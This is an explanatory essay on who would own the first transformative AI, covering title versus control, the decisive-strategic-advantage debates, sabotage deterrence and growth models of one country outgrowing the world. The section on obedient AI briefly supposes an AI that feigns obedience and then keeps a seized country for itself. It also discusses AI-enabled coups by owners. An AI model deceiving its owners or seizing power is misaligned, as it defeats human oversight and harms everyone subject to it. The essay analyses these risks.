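# Who would own the first transformative AI: its economic and political power, and whether it would be shared

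## What it means to own the first transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet. Companies in the United States and China are spending heavily to build one that would, and people who study this disagree about what would happen if one company or country succeeded well before everyone else. The winner might gain wealth and power that nobody could later take away. Or its rivals might have something just as good within a few months, in which case the winner would gain little more than a year of very high profits.

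### The basic terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test with three ways to pass. A system could pass if it could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. It could also pass by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or jobs that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what people cost. Finally, it could be a surveillance or autonomous weapons technology so advanced that it drove the transition itself. A system that passed in this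 third way would immediately raise the question of political power, regardless of its effect on wages.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares Karnofsky's wording with three alternatives and finds all four at least somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would require. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines the term as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. That threshold is easier to check, but it would miss an AI that did only a twentieth of the world's work, even if that included all weapons research, so Karnofsky's looser definition is probably better for questions about power. The change is enormous under any of these definitions. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a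 short note written only to stress that scale and to distinguish the term from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do nearly all the work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in virtually every field. In Karnofsky's view, either would likely be transformative, but a system could be transformative without being either, for example if it were superb at chemistry and useless at most other things. Writers often use newer terms such as "frontier AI" and "generative AI" interchangeably, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, and these add to older terms such as AGI and transformative AI. Such loose usage can confuse arguments about ownership. A proof that the owner of a superintelligence could do as it pleased would give no reason to think that a company with a very good automated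 chemist could do the same.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file is cheap, but the chips are expensive. Compute is the industry's word for the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

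Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others by sale, copying, publication, theft or independent invention. For example, an AI developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. A rival without access to the weights can still train its own model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation.

### Title, custody and power over use

Somebody who "owns" an AI system might hold legal title to the company and the weights, have physical custody of the chips on which the system runs, or have the practical power to decide who uses it and for what. Title, custody and control of a hammer usually belong to the same person, so there is little need to distinguish them, but with a frontier model they are often split between different parties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how far this split can go.

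Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares a base model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and which Anthropic kept for a small group of partners, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains. Anthropic held legal title to both models, but the votes, board seats and economic stakes in the company are divided among different parties. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing that autumn, the seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on the profits. A trust of people with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The firm's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Amazon's economic stake is roughly 9%, according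 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

The machines belong mostly to other companies. Anthropic gets its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and more recently from Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to the same prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Running a model requires loading its weights onto the chips, so Anthropic's most valuable file sits on hardware owned by firms that sell competing AI. This gives a supplier some control over how much computing capacity Claude has, and Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Owning the hardware does not give a supplier like Amazon the right to use Claude as it likes, and contracts and security measures presumably prevent it from doing so. Anthropic now plans data centres of its own,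 but outside partners will secure the sites and run them, and Anthropic will lease the compute (Forlini, 2026).

For the first three days, Anthropic also decided who could use the models. It had earlier thought a model of this class too disruptive to give to more than a handful of organisations, but less than three months later it chose to release a guarded public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic still owned the models and its suppliers still had the chips,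 but the US government now decided who could use the models.

It moved back, at least in part, when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Until then, the government had held a veto. It could stop other people from using Fable 5, but nothing in the order let it put the model to work on the government's own tasks. That difference matters for what people fear or hope from the first transformative AI, because nobody can run an economy or a country just by stopping others from using a model.

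Other arrangements split ownership differently. A developer that publishes its weights keeps whatever legal rights it has reserved, but permanently gives up nearly all practical power over how the model is used, because it cannot recall the copies. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without legal title. Legal title matters a lot in quiet times, when the profits go to whoever holds it, but it may matter least in a crisis, because it works only as long as courts and police enforce it.

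### Does a lead last, does the technology spread, and does control bring power?

How much it matters which company builds transformative AI first depends on whether that company stays ahead, whether it keeps the technology to itself, and whether it ends up in charge. People often treat these as one question, but a company that stays ahead may not keep the technology to itself, and one that does may not end up in charge.

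A leader could stay exactly six months ahead for twenty years while the technology still spread, because everyone else would always have what the leader had half a year earlier. The benefit to the leader depends on how much six months is worth, which could vary enormously. In most industries it would be worth some sales. If AI comes to do the research that improves AI, and each advance speeds up the next (an intelligence explosion), the latest six months might contain more progress than all the years before them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and finding that nobody had a clear answer.

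The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a lead can be temporary, because it would only have to last long enough to be used.

Power does not necessarily spread with the technology, either. If a developer published the weights of a transformative model, anyone could download it, but very few could run it on a large scale. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well large groups of AI chips work together, and China had 15%, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Most other countries would have to rent computers to run the model. The European Union, India, Japan and others hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it, which would make the chip figures less important. Segal is unsure that this is realistic.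 If frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and can also speed up their own improvement, Segal expects that these countries would never catch up.

A lasting lead may bring its owner little. If a slightly worse product is always on sale, competition can hold prices down until customers get most of the benefit. A government can also tax the profits or decide who the customers are. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, disliked the idea of the government choosing a company's customers. Segal regards the underlying question, whether the firms or the state should govern AI, as still open. Someone who already commands an army and a police force might not need the lead at all if the second-best model were good enough.

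As of early December 2026, the leading public model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also rank ahead of every Chinese developer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best open-weight model is the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts about three months behind the best public models. That comparison excludes unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier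 models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The leaders may therefore be more than three months ahead of everyone else, but outsiders cannot measure the gap. No model, released or unreleased, yet does half of the world's paid work.

### Why obedient AI could still be a catastrophe

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that systems will do things their makers never wanted, which alignment research tries to prevent. Ownership would remain a concern even if alignment succeeded completely, because a system that does exactly what its owner asks is as dangerous as what the owner asks for. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include this among the routes to disaster in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, writing that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended". For example, Segal writes that a company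 with superintelligence could seize power by launching cyberattacks, wielding political influence or designing new weapons.

A seizure of power using transformative AI could be far worse than an ordinary coup because it could be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki name three extreme endpoints: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. Read strictly, the definition does not cover a world in which a dozen people rule through their machines, since those dozen are human and have plenty of influence, but the other eight billion would be in much the same position as if it did. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey. AI that did those jobs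 on command would remove one of the oldest ways in which bad governments have ended.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that every step on such a path needs its own argument. Handing consequential decisions to AI does not disempower people as long as they keep effective rights over those decisions and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a single company owning the only transformative AI would not be a catastrophe until voters, courts, competitors and other states had all lost the means to undo its position. The evidence on whether that could happen is mixed.

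A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups that use AI to take over a state, doubts that the two worries trade off against each other, so that a world with obedient AI would have only its owners to fear. Anyone who told an AI to take over a country and then hand them the power would have to trust it to seize that power, and could not easily use other people to control it in the meantime. If the AI had only pretended to be obedient, it could most easily keep the country for itself then.

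## Arguments about whether the first project would pull ahead

The claim that whoever builds the first superintelligence will leave everyone else behind is much older than the companies now trying to build one, and for most of that time people have argued about it with hardly any data. The argument is mostly about how long the final advance would take compared with how many months or years the next project is behind.

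### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would soon fall far behind. This was the original "intelligence explosion". Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing had expected in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control.

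Good's argument compares machines with people and doesn't include a second project, so we can't infer from it whether the owner of the first machine would have the only one for a month or forever.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of its competitors to have a decisive strategic advantage. A project with that advantage might not use it. If it did use it to suppress competitors, it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

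Bostrom then compared the length of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with the usual gap between rival projects. To estimate that gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union raced, including the fission bomb and satellite launches. The second country followed the first by one month to five years. If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

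Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and one can still end up far more capable than the other. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the second project enters it six months after the first. Each AI takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intelligence of humanity. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, so it has three months to disable the follower before the follower reaches the crossover in month 15.

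### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, four months behind. If capability doubles every D months, the leader's capability is 2^(4/D) times the follower's. With a doubling every six months, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable. With a doubling every month, it is 16 times as capable, because four doublings fit into the four months. Faster growth therefore widens the gap in capability, even though the follower still reaches every milestone four months after the leader.

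The doubling time would probably change during the takeoff. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the AI's own effort adds to everyone else's, while recalcitrance keeps falling as capability rises. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability would become infinite 18 months after the crossover if physical limits didn't stop it sooner. On this curve, a follower four months behind would still look competitive for most of the takeoff. The leader is about 1.2 times ahead at the crossover, 1.8 times ahead a year later, and 5.4 times ahead at month 17. Three days before month 18, it is more than 40 times ahead.

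These figures all assume that the lag stays at four months while progress speeds up. If catching up sped up as much as research did, the lag would shrink along with the doubling time. A sixfold speed-up would cut the lag from four months to about twenty days, and the leader would still be only 1.6 times ahead.

Bostrom saw reasons for the lag between the leader and its followers to shrink or grow. Followers can narrow it by copying the leader, but a developer that falls too far behind may no longer understand what there is to copy. A leader might also guard its secrets better if AI did most of the work, since competitors couldn't hire away an AI as they could a disgruntled employee.

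Writing for an online reading group on the chapter, Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, added in the same discussion that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast.

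That arithmetic is now less reassuring, because a project that spends as much on compute as Anthropic currently does would need to multiply its productivity by several hundred, rather than 10,000, to reach the same fraction. Another member of the group objected that a project might not need to outproduce the world if it could get control of something smaller, such as the main armies.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

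The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether one project could leave the rest behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that wants money to develop a set of tools that each help improve the others. UberTool would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the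 early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that cut itself off from that community would presumably get fewer of them.

Hanson also listed things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards and rely on each other's parts, and it widens when there are legal barriers to sharing or early wins make later ones easier. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily in farming and industry. Hanson therefore expected the next big jump in growth to be worldwide, with many advancing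 together, unless the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those early farmers or industrialists faced.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was beside the point, because better tools did not change the brains of the engineers who used them. Science builds on earlier science, but the human brain has stayed almost the same. An AI that could rewrite every part of itself would not have this limit, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky saw no reason why such an AI would be limited to the pace of the wider economy, or would have to cooperate with a large society of equals. The AI programs of 2008 also shared very little of what they had learned with each other, so a rival could not easily take over a leader's knowledge.

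Hanson replied that being able to rewrite yourself does not give you the wisdom to do it usefully. He said economists already knew of many loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier. Larger populations produce more inventors, for example, and cheaper transport allows bigger markets. Few of these loops had led to explosive growth. He added that start-ups often have a coherent story about why their sales are about to explode, and that investors are right to be sceptical. Yudkowsky answered that such stories are sometimes true, as they were for Microsoft and Google.

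Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky asked how fast computer chips would have improved if the researchers designing them had been running on the latest chips. He argued that chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers a hundred times faster, so progress should speed up at least that much. Hanson preferred to start from models that economists had spent decades testing, and offered his own model that included machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that workers in Hanson's model became cheaper over time but never thought faster, which was the effect in question.

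Yudkowsky's observation about sharing no longer holds, now that rivals can use distillation or build on open-weight models. Hanson's example of Engelbart is also weaker now. Engelbart ran a small team that depended on outside funding, while a modern AI company has billions of dollars and customers worldwide, so it can collect many of those small insights for itself.

### Could gradual progress still produce a decisive lead?

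In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden explosion. Many people had concluded from this debate that gradual progress would keep everyone roughly level. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of a single project gaining the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

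The argument starts from the claim that, since industrialisation began, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and technology projects today quite often have leads that long. Kokotajlo did not expect secrets to leak 10 to 100 times faster too, because spies and defectors would still be people working inside human institutions. A project might therefore keep its lead for the few years that mattered.

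Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its inventions would fall behind. Companies routinely pay to use each other's private inventions, and a project that refused to sell its own would have less money for chips and everything else than competitors that traded and reinvested. Kokotajlo replied that investors had already kept unprofitable AI labs going for years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead in this way, but not that a company could.

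Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without handing it over, as Google does with search. This seems to answer much of Christiano's objection, since companies now sell access to frontier models this way. But competitors can still train their own models on the outputs they buy, a practice called distillation.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious problem, which none of the commenters had caught. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the original argument confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has hoarded enough ideas to put it three years ahead. If everyone then starts innovating ten times faster, the others can come up with the same number of ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need a hoard ten times as large.

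Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. This assumes that every project relies only on its own discoveries and keeps them all secret, the same assumption that produced the factor of 16 above. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90% are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gains slightly in distance but loses most of its lead in time.

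Kokotajlo decided that the original argument was wrong and that something close to the opposite was true, with a decisive lead becoming harder to keep the more widely progress is spread. Kokotajlo still thought a company could probably keep such a lead if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Time also may not be the right measure of the lead. One reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, which can keep growing even while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be a better model. Another reader argued that hoarding ideas gets easier if research speeds up much more than spying does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

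Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives another reason to doubt that one project would pull far ahead. Today's large language models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects reaching superintelligence to take at least months or years, with several projects advancing toward it at the same time.

### Why rivals might not wait

Besides trying to catch up, rivals could try to stop the leader. Bostrom noted in 2014 that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it instead, especially if the host country could not deter the attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state came close to dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project before it got there. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear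 mutual assured destruction.

The attacks could start with hacking or tampering with a model and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a stand-off might arise by default, and that the threat alone could make states hold back. It gives three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The North Korean case is not very encouraging, since the country still has nuclear weapons.

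*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides down, while a race speeds them up. But it also identifies a serious weakness in deterrence, which is that AI may improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage stops working. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a state could only threaten to hit them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that might secretly corrupt a training run would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and its rival would know that.

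*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a stable stand-off also requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing. That already looks difficult, given how little outsiders know about the leading companies' unreleased models. The threat of sabotage makes it harder by giving every project a reason to hide its progress.

Sabotage is also hard to time. On Bostrom's curve, a project four months behind the leader is only modestly less capable until the last few weeks. A rival that waited for clear proof of a decisive lead might have almost no time left to act, while one that acted sooner might attack a project that was never going to dominate anyone. The threat of sabotage probably makes it less likely that a project could race to superintelligence undisturbed, at least if its rivals are major powers. It does much less to protect countries that cannot sabotage anyone.

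### What argument alone can settle

The first project could pull ahead even if progress is gradual, because a fixed lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Rapid progress does not guarantee a runaway winner, because the lag between the leader and its rivals may shrink as well. Whether the lag shrinks depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own, how much of that it can keep secret, and how quickly others can copy the rest. Argument alone cannot settle these questions, which depend on facts about companies, espionage and chips. Researchers can measure present lags, but these may be a poor guide to the lags once AI does most of the research.

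Estimating how large a lead would be decisive is harder still. A 16-fold lead on some index of capability has no obvious military meaning. The critics whose objections Pimpale collects point out that a new weapon may take a lot of energy and many slow physical experiments to develop, however clever its designer, and that an army then has to make it work with its other forces and equipment. A losing nuclear power might still be able to launch a few missiles, so a decisive advantage over it would have to include a way to stop those missiles, such as finding all of its submarines or shooting down whatever they fired. A leader might avoid the problem by dominating economically instead, but it would have to outgrow the rest of the world while other countries were still free to respond.

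## Growth theory: whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. An economy grows superexponentially when the percentage keeps rising. If the percentage rises with the size of the economy, the larger of two economies will grow faster and make up more and more of their combined output.

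Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, and calls the conclusions tentative.

### Why growth might keep speeding up

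A country that keeps building machines today soon runs short of people to work with them. It can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take about twenty years to grow up. AI and robots that could do people's jobs would remove this limit. A factory owner could spend the profits on more chips and robots, then spend the profits from their output on still more.

Something like this loop may have operated before. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) points out that growth in world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150. For most of that history, more output could support more people, who had more ideas. Extra output stopped leading to more people when richer families started having fewer children. In slides for the Bank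 of England, the economist Anton Korinek likewise describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age and says AI would make labour reproducible again.

Machines that only copied themselves would make growth fast but steady, since twice as many robots would produce twice as much. For growth to keep speeding up, the machines must also improve as the economy grows, for example because a larger economy can fund more research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated automating both. When they automated all software research and just 5% of other sectors, growth in their simulation became infinite within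 six years.

Davidson's simplest case has no trade between countries and no copying. Each economy follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output and t is the number of years since the start. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. If k is 0.001, the leader, with a starting output of 60, initially grows at 6% a year, and the rest of the world, with a starting output of 40, initially grows at 4%.

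| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

Under the equation, the leader's output would become infinite two months after the last row of the table. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth until physical limits start to matter.

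The rest of the world stays eight years and four months behind, the time it takes to grow from 40 to 60, while the gap in output grows. The gap can become very large even if output never approaches infinity. If two economies grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the other.

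### Trade, suppliers and copying

Countries trade, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the world alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc that wants to outgrow everyone else must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. This seems doubtful, since Britain started with a tiny share and had much more room to multiply it. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

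Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a leader with more than half of world output suddenly ends trade, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. In the example above, the two economies would drop to 20 and 13, and the leader would still pull ahead, but more slowly. This result depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to 20 and the rest of the world stayed at 40, the rest of the world would outgrow the leader. A leader could reduce this danger by cutting its ties gradually, or by threatening to cut them to get better terms. Davidson expects that a leader would think lasting dominance worth a short period of slower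 growth.

Copying is a bigger problem for the leader because it changes how fast the follower grows. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States while they were catching up, partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. Suppose that each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus some share of the other's, because it can use part of what the other learns. If neither copies the other, the leader is 51 times as large as the rest of the world by the time its own output has grown a hundredfold. If each can use half of what the other learns, the leader is about 4.3 times as large at that point. If each can use nine tenths, it is 1.7 times as large. If they share everything, the leader stays 1.5 times as large, as it was at the start.

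A leading country would find it hard to prevent nearly all copying of its technology. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology, because they would want to use other countries' workers and factories. An American AI company might, for example, sell its system's advice to a German manufacturer, which would build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make American companies richer, and it might lose the customers to China.

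If secrets leak at human speed, as Kokotajlo argues, that would help the leader. German engineers without advanced AI might need a year to work out how a robot was made, and the robot could be obsolete by then. But followers would probably have AI too, either rented from the leader's companies or a few months out of date, and that AI could speed up copying as well as invention. So diffusion would be weakest if one project had superintelligence and sold nothing that would help others copy its products.

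Members of a bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world might still hesitate, because the bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, so anyone who joins the first group risks being left out of the second. Davidson doesn't find this very worrying for a would-be leader. A single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away, and a bloc of democracies might stay together because its members share an ideology and no smaller group inside it would have a separate one.

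Davidson concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it led in AI, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep the technology from spreading. A country whose companies compete freely for foreign customers wouldn't be making that effort. A small group that had seized the government might, and so might the United States and its allies, acting together against authoritarian countries. Export controls on chips are a first step toward that allied effort.

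### Space and the single company

A leader could also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system could have an economy far larger than everyone else's combined. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes two possible outcomes. If countries claimed space in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the new resources and be no more dominant than before. But a country that had temporarily reached 90% could make that share permanent. Without the new resources, the others would eventually catch up, once the leader ran out of technology to discover.

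If the first country into space could take nearly everything there, a much smaller lead might be enough to outgrow the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. The first country to build industry in space would also have an advantage because its rivals would still have to escape Earth's gravity. It is unclear whether this would let the leader exclude them. They could see the launches and would have strong reasons to demand a share while they could still threaten the leader. A lead of a few months would also matter little in space unless the leader could build an enormous industry in that time.

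A single company would need to build almost as fast. In an appendix, Davidson imagines a company that monopolizes frontier AI and so controls nearly all of the world's mental work. It still needs productive physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, and the world's stock is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the company somehow acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. It ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else, if its capital doubles every month, but only $1.7 trillion if its capital doubles once a year.

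Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and so thought the company would probably fail. A later revision to the appendix says that the relevant moment is after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when monthly doubling would be more plausible. Construction is much slower today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that new power plants and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, and works through an example in which automated factories double roughly every two and a half years. It adds that fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, so physics doesn't rule out machines that double much faster. A company would at least find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because one management would decide on all of them. Its own government would probably be the larger obstacle,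 since it would see a private firm building an industrial base that could make weapons.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no realistic chance of leading, and they could fall far behind even if nobody tried to exclude them. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), written for Coefficient Giving, uses a simple model to show how. In the model, firms automate the tasks that make up each job once a machine can do them more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, firms automate more tasks, but firms in poor countries do so later because their workers cost less and their machines cost more to finance, power and repair.

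These costs determine the length of the delay. If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country's firms must wait for a little over three halvings, or about ten years. Latham-Proença checked this against historical estimates by Comin and Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow-adopting countries about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones reached them about eight years after. Poor countries then used new technologies less intensively, so Latham-Proença added a few years to the delay.

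In the central case, AI raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. The 18% comes from earlier work by Korinek and Suh, who assumed that $2 of machines produce $1 of output a year in a fully automated economy. People in that economy eventually reinvest 56% of output, which adds 28% to the stock of machines each year, while 10% wears out, so the stock grows by 18%. Poor countries get the same increase in growth ten years later.

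Latham-Proença then compares a developing country that adopts AI ten years late with the same country adopting it immediately. The income gap widens until year 25 because the early adopter has a larger growth boost until then. By that point, the early adopter has had ten more years' worth of growth at an extra 16 percentage points, so its income is e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, times as high. After that, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant.

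With these settings, the late adopter still does very well by today's standards, as its average income per person rises from $4,200 to over $20,000 in 25 years. With immediate adoption, it would have passed $100,000. For the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, Latham-Proença values the income lost to late adoption as highly as saving about 1.9 billion lives.

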